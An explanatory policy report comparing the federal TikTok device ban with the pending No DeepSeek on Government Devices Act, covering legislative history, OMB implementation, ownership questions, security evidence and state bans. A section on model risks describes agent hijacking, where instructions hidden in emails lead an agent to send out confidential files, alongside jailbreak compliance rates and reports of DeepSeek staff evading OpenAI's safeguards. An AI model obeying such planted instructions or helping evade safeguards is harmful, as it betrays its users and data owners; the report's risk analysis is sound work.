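# The TikTok Ban on Government Devices as the Template for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act

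## The two measures and what they require

The No TikTok on Government Devices Act is a December 2022 United States law that bans the video app TikTok from equipment that federal agencies use. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act is a February 2025 bill, still not law, that would ban the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in almost the same words. Both are government-device bans, which keep named software off equipment a government owns or controls but do not restrict private use.

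TikTok is a social network for short videos. ByteDance, a privately held company based in Beijing, owned all of it until January 2026, when a joint venture with mostly American investors took over the US version. DeepSeek is an AI start-up in Hangzhou, founded in 2023. Its chief executive also created High-Flyer, a hedge fund that is reportedly DeepSeek's only funder, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill, *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). DeepSeek's chatbot app sends whatever a user types to servers the company runs and displays the reply. The model behind the app is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on other machines without any contact with DeepSeek.

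### How the TikTok act became law

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the first version of the bill in March 2020. The Senate passed it that August by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a roll call if no senator objects. It went no further, and Hawley reintroduced it in April 2021 as S. 1143. *Hawley Bill to Ban TikTok on Government Devices Passes Senate Unanimously*, from the senator's office, describes both attempts. The Senate passed the bill unanimously again on December 14, 2022, the same day its homeland security committee formally reported it. The House received S. 1143 on December 15 and held it "at the desk", according to ProPublica's *No TikTok on Government Devices Act*, but took no further action.

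The House never voted separately on S. 1143, whose text became law as part of a larger bill. On December 20, 2022, congressional leaders unveiled a $1.7 trillion annual government funding package that included the TikTok ban. The Federal Times reported in *Congress moves to ban TikTok from US government devices* (2022) that the ban would bind the executive branch but did not appear to cover Congress, where a handful of members had TikTok accounts. The Senate passed the package 68 to 29 and the House 225 to 201. President Biden signed it on December 29, and the TikTok act became Division R of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023.

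The No TikTok on Government Devices Act fits on a page and relies on the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, to put it into effect. The act gave OMB 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove the app. A month in, Senator Hawley complained to OMB's director, Shalanda Young, that he had "yet to see any signs of progress," in a letter his office published as *Hawley Demands OMB Expedite Implementation of TikTok Ban on Government Devices* (2023). Young issued the standards on February 27, 2023, the sixtieth day.

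### What agencies and contractors had to do

The standards are in OMB memorandum M-23-13, *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023), which gave agencies 30 days, until March 29, to find and remove TikTok from their equipment and prevent it from being reinstalled. They also had to block internet traffic from agency-owned equipment to TikTok. The statute mentions only "removal", so the blocking requirement was OMB's addition. Without it, an employee could delete the app and open the same videos in a browser. In the same 30 days, each agency had to set up a process for deciding on exceptions.

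Agencies had more time to change their contracts. By day 90 (May 28), they could sign no new contract that called for TikTok, and they had to rewrite or stop using old ones that did. By day 120 (June 27), they had to include the ban in new solicitations and in any extension of an existing contract if the contractor might use information technology. Each agency's chief information officer had to sign a notice to OMB by day 90 that the work was complete, and agencies had to submit a count of exceptions by day 120.

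Young kept those exceptions narrow. Only an agency head or a delegate could grant one, for a specific program and never for a whole agency, and it had to be reviewed within a year. TikTok had to be critical to the mission, with no workable alternative. For each exception, the agency had to record the date, category, circumstances and duration, and what it was doing to keep TikTok away from sensitive data. The memorandum also required any agency that found a substantial supply-chain risk in an app outside the act to report it to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that handles such risks.

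The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which together write the Federal Acquisition Regulation, put an interim purchasing rule for contractors into force on June 2, 2023, without waiting for public comment. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023) required contracting officers to include a new clause, 52.204-27, in solicitations from that day and to add it by July 3 to existing contracts under which agencies place repeat orders. Small purchases and off-the-shelf products were not exempt. In fiscal year 2022, the government had awarded contracts to 116,133 firms and other entities, 76,206 of them small businesses.

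The three agencies nonetheless expected the burden to be light. Earlier bans on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment require contractors to file reports, and the telecommunications ban also requires them to search their supply chains. The TikTok clause requires neither. The agencies assumed that firms already had tools to block a website and delete an app, which is reasonable for TikTok but less so for a DeepSeek model inside another vendor's product. Courtney's *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40* has since folded the clause into a broader clause, 52.240-91, for Homeland Security contracts from November 3, 2025, with the TikTok definition unchanged.

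The best public evidence of how well the TikTok ban worked comes from one agency, the Internal Revenue Service, whose compliance the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tested in 2023. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023) reports that the IRS blocked TikTok on 6,300 mobile devices before the act passed. But 23 phones in the communications office could still download the app, because managers had classed them as "unmanaged". The larger gap was in the criminal investigation division, where more than 2,800 mobile devices and the computers of about 900 employees could reach TikTok's website. As of August 2023, the division had neither blocked access nor requested the law-enforcement exception that might have covered it. IRS management accepted five of the inspectors' six recommendations and rejected the one about blocking access on those 2,800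 devices.

In May 2023, the Treasury Department went beyond the act and told its bureaus to block 26 sites and apps linked to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. When inspectors tested the list on June 1, IRS computers blocked 25 of the 26, and IRS phones blocked five. The IRS fixed both immediately. This is only one agency, but it wanted to comply and had started early, and it still needed outside inspectors to find the gaps.

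### The two texts side by side

The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (H.R. 1121, 2025) follows Hawley's *No TikTok on Government Devices Act* clause by clause. This comparison uses the 2021 version of Hawley's bill, S. 1143, whose definitions and 60-day clause became part of the spending law.

| Clause | TikTok act | DeepSeek bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered application | "the social networking service TikTok" | "the DeepSeek application" | Product name; "service" becomes "application" |
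| Successors | Any later app or service from ByteDance or an entity it owns | Any later app or service from High Flyer or an entity it owns | Owner's name |
| Who must comply | Executive agencies, as 41 U.S.C. 133 defines them | Same | None |
| Information technology | Definition in 40 U.S.C. 11101 | Same | None |
| Deadline | OMB writes removal standards within 60 days | Same | None |
| Exceptions | Law enforcement, national security, security researchers | Same | None |
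| Risk mitigation | Agencies plan and document safeguards for each authorized use | Same | None |

The two measures even require OMB to consult the same four officials. Apart from the names, the DeepSeek bill changes one "requiring" to "that require" and shortens the long title. It omits everything OMB worked out after the TikTok ban passed: the block on internet traffic, the one-year limit on exceptions, and the contract deadlines. If the bill passed, OMB would have to decide all of these again, though it could presumably reuse M-23-13 with little editing.

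The switch from ByteDance to High-Flyer is the change that could cause trouble. ByteDance owned TikTok outright when Congress named it, but High-Flyer's relationship to DeepSeek is less clear. Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, calls the fund DeepSeek's parent company, while the Congressional Research Service says only that it is reportedly DeepSeek's sole funder, and a company can fund another without owning it.

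That difference became more important in July 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets statutes for the executive branch, decided what "owned" means in the TikTok act. The White House had asked whether federal employees could put TikTok on their work phones now that it was run by the joint venture, in which ByteDance had kept a 19.9 percent stake. The office's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that they could if their agency agreed. It gave three reasons for reading "owned" as a controlling stake. First, people who know corporate structure do not call a minority shareholder the owner of a company. Second, the 2024 law that forced TikTok's sale, which deals with the same problem, allows foreign stakes below 20 percent. Third, a shareholder without control cannot order a company to hand over data, which was the danger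 Congress had in mind. The opinion concedes that the comparison with the 2024 law could support the opposite reading, since Congress included an exception for divestiture in that law but not in the earlier one.

The Office of Legal Counsel also held that the words "the social networking service TikTok" cover only a TikTok that ByteDance controls. On the same reading, "the DeepSeek application" in the DeepSeek bill would mean an app from High-Flyer or a company High-Flyer controls. If the chief executive personally held the controlling stake in DeepSeek, a literal reader could argue that the bill does not cover DeepSeek's own app. That argument would probably fail, because the office relied on purpose as much as on text, and a bill with DeepSeek in its title is clearly meant to cover DeepSeek. The gap is more serious for successors, because the copied clause would not cover a new app from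 a sister company that High-Flyer finances but does not control.

The opinion also means that the 2022 act, the model for the DeepSeek bill, no longer covers the version of TikTok that Americans can download. Agencies may still ban that version from their own phones, but the act does not require them to.

### Which devices count

Both measures cover information technology as federal law defines it, and that definition depends more on who uses the equipment and for what than on who owns it. Neither text uses the phrase "government device" outside its title.

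The TikTok act clearly covers agency phones because the agency uses them directly, and the DeepSeek bill would cover them too, unless the agency head has granted an exception. How the agency labels a phone makes no difference. Managers had not applied the ban to the 23 IRS phones because they never connected to the IRS network, but the inspectors still counted them as covered.

The statutory definition covers a contractor's equipment if the contract requires its use, either expressly or "to a significant extent" in doing the job. It excludes equipment that the contractor acquires "incidental to a federal contract", and a consulting firm could argue that its ordinary office laptops fall under this exclusion. The purchasing rule leaves much less room for that argument because the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2202 Prohibition* extends the ban to any information technology that the contractor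 uses or provides under the contract. The firm may therefore allow TikTok only on laptops that are never used for federal work, which rules out one on which an analyst writes a report for an agency.

The DeepSeek bill uses the same definition as the TikTok ban, but it would need a new purchasing rule because the existing one names ByteDance. Contractors would face some uncertainty until regulators wrote that rule, which for TikTok took five months from the president's signature. Senator Jacky Rosen, who leads the Senate version of the bill, seems to have wanted something firmer. In May 2025, she and Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a separate measure aimed specifically at contractors who use DeepSeek on federal work. Senator Cassidy's office announced it in *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek* (2025).

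The hardest case is an employee's own phone. If its owner never uses it for work, neither measure applies. If a contractor's employee uses it for the contract, the purchasing rule explicitly covers it. For federal employees, M-23-13 does not mention personal phones, and the IRS and OMB disagreed about whether it covers them. About 770 people at the IRS were using their own phones for work under a bring-your-own-device program. OMB told the inspectors that its memorandum covers any device used for an agency's work, whoever owns it, and that agencies had to update such programs. IRS officials answered that the phones were not government property and that dictating what people installed on them would violate constitutional rights. They eventually agreed to raise the question with OMB by October 2024.

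OMB's reading fits the text better, since the definition depends on whether the agency uses the equipment. The IRS has a point about enforcement, because it had no way to manage which apps people put on those phones. A DeepSeek ban with the same definition would bring back the same dispute. The sponsors mention only "government-issued devices" in their description, which is narrower than the definition they copied.

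### The DeepSeek bill in Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, announced the bill on February 6, 2025, though the official record dates its introduction to February 7. Both sit on the House intelligence committee. In the announcement from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), they cited research linking DeepSeek's code to a Chinese state-owned telecom company. Gottheimer explicitly named TikTok as the precedent, saying, "We've seen China's playbook before with TikTok". Seventeen cosponsors from both parties joined him, including John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, and the House referred the bill to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

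Rosen introduced S. 765, the Senate version of the U.S. Congress's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), on February 27 with two Republicans, Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts. CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarizes its provisions, which match the House bill's, including the 60-day deadline and the High-Flyer clause. S. 765 went to the committee that had handled Hawley's bill.

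Neither bill appears to have moved since. In June 2026 the only published text of H.R. 1121 was still the introduced version. PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* still listed S. 765 as in committee in September 2026. Both bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes one in the few weeks left. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, as Hawley did with the TikTok bill in 2021.

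Two other DeepSeek bans did become law, and like the TikTok act, they passed as part of a larger "must-pass" bill. The annual defense authorization act is one of the few bills that Congress treats as must-pass every year, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, has one DeepSeek section for the intelligence agencies and another for the Pentagon.

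The intelligence provision, section 6604, began as section 405 of the House's intelligence bill. It became law when Congress attached the whole intelligence bill to the defense act as Division F, as the contents list of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows. The wording, which AGORA reproduces in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, resembles that of the TikTok act, with a 60-day deadline, standards for removal, and exceptions that require risk mitigation. But the Director of National Intelligence writes the standards instead of OMB, and the exceptions cover national security and research, with no separate one for law enforcement. The definition of the covered application omits High-Flyer and includes any successor to the DeepSeek app, whoever makes it, which avoids the question of ownership. The section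 applies only to "national security systems", a legal category that includes classified and mission-critical systems but excludes routine ones such as payroll.

Section 1532, which applies to the Defense Department, departs much further from the template. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and devices, and set the same deadline for ending contractors' use of it on defense contracts. The ban covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek develops, which includes the models as well as the app. It also covers AI from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High-Flyer holds at least a 20 percent stake, which is much broader than H.R. 1121's "owned by". The Secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for research, testing,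 military operations and mission-critical work, in place of standing exceptions.

The same section comes close to a class-based ban, one that covers every product meeting a test. The test here covers AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and any others on certain federal blacklists. The Secretary must "consider" guidance excluding AI from such companies where it poses a security risk, but may decide against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* overstates this requirement by listing systems from those countries among the things the section prohibits.

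Like the TikTok ban, the DeepSeek bans were included in a bill that had to pass, but they covered less of the government. The 2022 spending law included Hawley's entire ban, which applied to every executive agency. The 2025 defense act included new, partial bans and left out the civilian departments that make up most of what H.R. 1121 would add. Those departments had no government-wide DeepSeek ban until October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered the company's products off their systems, as KSL reported in *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

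## The national-security argument, premise by premise

The case for keeping either app off government devices rests on four premises:

1. The product collects sensitive data from government users.
2. Chinese authorities can obtain that data.
3. The data would be useful to them.
4. Removing the product from government devices reduces the danger at an acceptable cost.

The DeepSeek bill's sponsors did not wait for proof of all this. *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (Confino, 2025) quotes a statement in which LaHood said that DeepSeek "stores the information for unidentified use by the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). Gottheimer was more careful. He said in an interview for *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has ‘tried many, many’ times* (Confino, 2025) that he had requested a classified briefing to learn what DeepSeek had already collected and how it was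 connected to the Chinese government, and he described the ban as a first step while Congress investigated. Acting before the facts are known is reasonable if the ban does little harm, so the fourth premise matters more than the sponsors' statements suggest.

### What the apps collect

Nobody seriously disputes that TikTok collects a lot of data. It records what people watch, and it can obtain a phone's location and contacts. When the Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law forcing TikTok's sale, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed to its "vast troves of personal information about tens of millions of Americans". Many other apps collect the same things, so collection alone cannot justify a ban on TikTok, and the argument also depends on the app's connection to China.

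For DeepSeek, the best evidence is the company's own privacy policy. In early 2025, DeepSeek disclosed in the policy that it collected users' chat history, device details and typing patterns, and that it sent this data to China. A company has little reason to exaggerate these practices, and the policy made no exception for government employees.

NowSecure (2025), a Chicago firm that sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices to see what it sent. The app had switched off App Transport Security, an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted. On first launch, it sent registration and device details, such as the language setting and operating system, unencrypted, so anyone on the network path could read or alter them. It also sent tracking data to Volcengine, a cloud service run by ByteDance. That data included the device's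 name, which on many iPhones contains the owner's name.

NowSecure found careless security elsewhere in the app. One function encrypted data using an outdated method and a key written into the app's code, although in the firm's example the data was only a user ID. The testers also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone. An attacker could do the same only under certain conditions, notably with the unlocked phone in hand.

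NowSecure's tests showed that an eavesdropper could learn about a user's phone, but not that one could read the user's chats. The unencrypted traffic in its examples was device data, and the chat addresses in its list of connections all use encryption. NowSecure's summary still lists users' prompts among the data at risk. Chats did leak in a separate incident, when DeepSeek left a database unsecured. 9to5Mac reported that it held more than a million log entries, including chat history and secret keys.

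The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) reports that the university's technology staff confirmed the missing encryption. But a Pixel Envy blog post, *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek A.I. App for iOS*, argues that NowSecure's most pressing concerns have little to do with the app's country of origin. This is true of the encryption, because a careless developer anywhere could have shipped the same flaws, and DeepSeek could fix them in an update. NowSecure also acknowledged that many apps track their users in similar ways.

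The objection does not apply to the chats themselves. DeepSeek's chatbot must receive a question to answer it, so even a perfectly encrypted version of the app would send the question to DeepSeek. NowSecure hoped DeepSeek would repair the flaws, but thought American agencies would find it difficult to mitigate the risk of data being stored and processed in China.

### Whether Chinese authorities can obtain the data

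The public evidence about TikTok concerns ByteDance's access to data. In 2024 the Justice Department alleged that ByteDance employees in China had obtained sensitive information about American users, including their views on abortion, religion and gun control, through a workplace messaging system called Lark. ByteDance had also tracked journalists. Neither episode shows that the Chinese state received anything, and TikTok called the government's fears "hypothetical". The federal appeals court in Washington still deferred to the government's prediction that TikTok would probably comply with demands from Beijing, but that deference does not prove the prediction correct. The public record may understate the evidence, because the Justice Department had also filed classified documents in the case.

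This premise is much weaker now than in 2022 for the U.S. version of TikTok, because ByteDance no longer controls the company that runs it.

DeepSeek is a simpler case because its servers are in China. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In an order published in October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security similarly stated that Chinese law gives the government's cyber and intelligence arms extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order's risk findings at length.

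The sponsors relied more on a reported link to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that American regulators have barred from the US market since 2019. In February 2025 Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, inspected the code of DeepSeek's website and found what appeared to be deliberately hidden code that could send user data to CMPassport.com, a site China Mobile controls. The inspection did not show that any data had been sent there. The code may also have an innocent purpose, since a login page that serves Chinese customers might need to check a phone number with their carrier, but that would not explain why anyone would hide it.

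The House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan panel that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, made the strongest claims. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), it announced that the app "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party". The committee's report does not fully support this claim. The committee relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy, Feroot's inspection and other outside security research, and it concedes that the extent of data transmission to China Mobile "remains unconfirmed". "Covertly" is also an odd word for a transfer that DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy.

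According to the committee's report, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en formally owns 99 percent of DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the partnership. High-Flyer, which the DeepSeek bill names as the owner, is therefore formally a sister company. This hardly changes the risk of state access, because Liang and DeepSeek are subject to Chinese law either way.

Homeland Security's order does not independently confirm any of this. Its footnotes cite the privacy policy, the committee's report and the NowSecure analysis, so the evidence the department made public in October 2026 dated largely from early 2025. Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order in July 2026, seventeen months after NowSecure tested the app, although NowSecure had advised customers to test every new version. The department also reviewed evidence from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, and that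 evidence may include material that is not in the notice.

The public evidence establishes that DeepSeek holds the data in China and that the Chinese state has the legal power to demand it. None of the sources shows the state doing so. A defender of the ban can fairly reply that an intelligence service would keep such a demand secret, and that the premise requires only that the authorities can obtain the data. The evidence supports that premise, but LaHood's and the committee's statements went beyond it.

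### What the data would be worth

TikTok collects data on a user's location, contacts and viewing habits, while DeepSeek receives whatever an official types or uploads. Any one fact from TikTok is nearly worthless, but months of them could reveal where an employee works and whom a foreign service might approach. A single upload to DeepSeek, such as a draft contract, a personnel complaint or the code of an agency's payment system, could be more valuable than a year of viewing history.

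Homeland Security argued in its order that prompts from government users "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". NowSecure gave an example of how device data adds to that intelligence. Two people ask a chatbot which elements are commonly used as nanoparticles. The first looks like a student writing a paper, while the second is using the latest iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and so becomes a target for espionage. NowSecure called the example contrived, but it shows why an innocuous question may interest an intelligence service once it knows who is asking.

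An intelligence service could buy much of the device data without relying on either app. NowSecure noted that such data from millions of apps is easy to purchase, and cited a breach at Gravy Analytics, a data broker, as evidence of how much these firms collect. This weakens the argument about TikTok more than the one about DeepSeek, because brokers sell locations and device details but wouldn't normally have the unpublished draft an official might enter into a chatbot.

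Most questions people ask chatbots are dull, and officials are not supposed to enter classified material into a public one, but a great deal of sensitive government information is unclassified, including tax records and procurement bids. The better objection is that an official should not paste tax records into any public chatbot, whoever owns it. A ban on DeepSeek would change who receives the records, which has some benefit, but would not stop officials from sharing them.

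### Risks that come from the model

Besides worrying about data, TikTok's critics worried that Beijing could secretly adjust what the app showed people. The similar worry about DeepSeek is that its answers are slanted. The House committee's report cites a finding that the chatbot altered or suppressed its responses on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases. The committee's press release changed this to 85 percent of *all* responses, a much larger claim that the report does not support. The report also distinguishes filters that delete an answer before the user sees it from biases within the model itself. Either could mislead an official drafting a memo on Taiwan, though a refusal is at least easy to notice.

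Officials now also use AI models as agents, which read emails, browse websites and take actions on a user's behalf. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studies an attack called agent hijacking. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as though its user had given them. A hijacked agent might send the attacker confidential files.

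The center published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec. The main security results, which BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* summarizes, were these:

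| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | Baseline |
| Malicious requests, using a "jailbreak" to get around safeguards | Its most secure model complied with 94 percent | 8 percent |
| Repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times the American rate | Baseline |

The hijacking result matters most for a government agency. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. The jailbreak result is more dramatic but less relevant, because it measures how readily a model helps a user who wants to do harm, and an agency worries mainly about employees who mean no harm.

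One reason for caution about the evaluation is that NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An agency may design its tests to produce the answer its boss wants. But a modest bias in the design couldn't explain a gap between 94 percent and 8 percent. The bigger limitation is that the evaluation covered models from 2025, and DeepSeek has released newer ones since.

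A later test also suggests that Chinese models are not inherently weak on security. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. GLM-5.2's safeguards were still mixed, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

There is less evidence that DeepSeek writes insecure code. An agency could install a program DeepSeek had written without noticing a flaw in it, and Homeland Security warned in its order that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But the research it cited was about the iPhone app, and flaws in the app are not evidence about the security of code the model writes. NIST's evaluation included software engineering, but a model can solve a programming task with insecure code.

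Unlike the data argument, the hijacking argument does not depend on help from Beijing or a server in China, a difference the sponsors did not discuss. Any criminal could hijack a badly defended agent. That is a good reason to keep a weak model out of an agency's email system, but it would apply equally to a weak American model.

### Whether removal helps, and at what cost

The benefit of removing DeepSeek depends on how much federal employees were using it, and there is very little evidence that they were. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, found no public disclosure that any agency had been running DeepSeek's models or software in its operational systems before the order. The Commerce Department and the Navy had already banned it from their devices, KSL reported. NowSecure wrote in 2025 that government employees were among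 the app's users but gave no number. The same seems to be true of TikTok where anyone has checked, since the Internal Revenue Service had begun blocking it before Congress acted.

An agency also appears to lose little by giving up DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek's models are mostly free to use, but NIST found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average to run. Finding DeepSeek inside other companies' products is harder, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. TikTok never posed that problem on the same scale, because an agency could find it by looking for an app.

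The strongest objection is that employees keep their own phones. The Homeland Security order, like the two measures, does not stop individuals or private businesses from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) explains. This objection nearly defeats the location-tracking argument for the TikTok ban, because an employee who also carries a personal phone with TikTok on it is just as easy to follow. The ban still has the smaller but real benefit of keeping the app away from contacts and files on the work phone.

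The objection is weaker against a ban on DeepSeek. The dangerous material is mostly on work computers, and an employee who wants DeepSeek to summarize a 60-page contract would have to move the document to a personal device first, which takes effort and probably breaks other rules. Some people would do it anyway, particularly if their agency gave them no chatbot of its own, and short questions are easy to retype. The ban would not prevent these workarounds, but it would stop casual uploads, which are probably much more common.

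The Chinese government disputes the whole justification. On October 20, 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China "consistently opposes the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' legitimate interests (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). Despite the article's headline, DeepSeek itself had not responded.

Mao's complaint has some force against the malware warning, for which Homeland Security published so little evidence, but much less against the ban as a whole. The ban is a government's choice about what runs on its own computers, and DeepSeek remains free to serve everyone else. Mao's reported remarks also did not address the central claim, that Chinese authorities could demand the data DeepSeek stores.

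### Training on American models' outputs

American officials also accuse DeepSeek of copying American AI models. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about "distillation", training one AI model on the outputs of another. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from leading American models since at least late 2024. The House committee had made a similar charge in 2025, citing OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek employees had evaded its safeguards to collect its models' reasoning. Beijing has dismissed the distillation claims, according to Chan.

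Politicians tend to combine the complaint about distillation with the one about spying. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee and cosponsored the DeepSeek bill, welcomed the Homeland Security order by calling DeepSeek a tool to "spy, steal, and subvert export controls". A device ban can reduce only the spying. Distillation happens when DeepSeek queries American companies' models, and deleting an app from a federal laptop does not stop it. Homeland Security did not cite the advisory in its order.

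The advisory slightly supports the data argument. The three agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If that is right, DeepSeek is closer to the state than an ordinary private company, which makes it somewhat more plausible that it would hand over user data. But this is an inference from one kind of conduct to another, and the state has the legal power to demand the data whether or not the agencies are right.

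## State bans on TikTok and DeepSeek

Congress has not passed the DeepSeek bill, but at least 14 states have banned DeepSeek from state government devices, 12 of them by mid-April 2025. Governors or state technology officials issued all of these bans except in Kansas, where the legislature passed a law. The state bans differ in wording far more than the two federal measures do. Some cover one company's apps, while others cover every AI product with specified ties to China.

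### The TikTok bans of 2022

Nebraska banned TikTok from state devices in 2020, but the idea spread only after South Dakota did the same in late November 2022. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas followed on December 7, a week after the FBI's director had voiced concern about the app, according to The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott bans TikTok on state phones and computers* (2022). Georgia and New Hampshire joined about a week later. One News Page's *Georgia becomes latest to ban TikTok from state computers* counted Georgia's Brian Kemp as at least the twelfth Republican governor to act. All of this happened before the federal act became law. More than half of state governments eventually banned TikTok from their devices, according to Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*

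The governors' orders took effect quickly. Within an hour of Kemp's announcement, Georgia's transportation department posted a farewell video to its 2,834 TikTok followers, according to Fortune's *TikTok and other Tencent apps banned* (2022). Kemp exempted public universities, many of which used TikTok to recruit students.

Some legislatures later wrote the bans into law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1893*, passed in 2023, defines TikTok and its successors in almost the same words as the federal act, including the phrase "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". The Justice Department's reading of "owned" as a controlling stake does not bind Texas, but the same argument could be made about the new American TikTok under the state's law. The Texas law also lets the governor add other social media apps by proclamation. Georgia passed a broader law in 2023 against social media platforms under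 the influence of foreign adversaries. Neither law covered DeepSeek, because it is not social media.

In January 2023, a committee of security officials put TikTok on the State of Nevada's *Banned Technology List* (2023). The list also includes Grammarly, an American writing assistant. It gives no reason, but Grammarly, like a chatbot, sends what people type to its maker's servers, so Nevada may have been worried about this before DeepSeek existed.

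### The DeepSeek bans of 2025

Abbott also issued the first state ban on DeepSeek, a week before Representatives Gottheimer and LaHood introduced their bill. New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. The two congressmen wrote to the mayor of Washington, D.C., and to 47 governors, presumably all those who had not yet banned DeepSeek. StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) describes the letter and lists 12 states with bans as of April 14. Bans in Georgia and Louisiana bring the total to 14.

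| State | Date | Instrument | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | January 31, 2025 | Governor's addition to a list | DeepSeek and five other apps |
| New York | February 10 | Governor's statewide ban | DeepSeek |
| Virginia | February 11 | Executive order | All DeepSeek applications |
| Iowa | February 19 | Governor's directive | DeepSeek and several other Chinese apps |
| South Dakota | March | Announcement under a 2023 executive order | DeepSeek and RedNote |
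| Nebraska | March 5 | Executive order | Software from "affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party" |
| Tennessee | March 6 | Addition to a list | DeepSeek and Manus |
| Arkansas | March 6 | Governor's announcement | DeepSeek, RedNote and Lemon8 |
| Oklahoma | March 21 | Chief information officer's ban | DeepSeek |
| Alabama | March 26 | Governor's memo | DeepSeek, Manus and "similar harmful technologies" |
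| North Dakota | By April 14 | Technology agency's controls | DeepSeek |
| Kansas | April 8 | Statute | DeepSeek and AI models controlled by six countries |
| Georgia | 2025 | Technology agency's memo | The same six apps as Texas |
| Louisiana | April 2025 or later | Executive order | Free AI tools from hostile foreign governments |

RedNote and Lemon8 are social media apps, and Manus is an AI agent. Tennessee banned Manus on the day it launched, according to *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (Office of the Tennessee Governor, 2025).

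The highest published count is "at least 17" states, in BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*, but that count is questionable. It omits Louisiana and includes Pennsylvania, where only the Treasury Department banned DeepSeek. It also includes Nevada, whose 2023 list predates DeepSeek, though the state may have updated it since. BGR lists North Carolina without details. Montana's ban is also partial, covering only the state's Department of Justice, according to MeriTalk.

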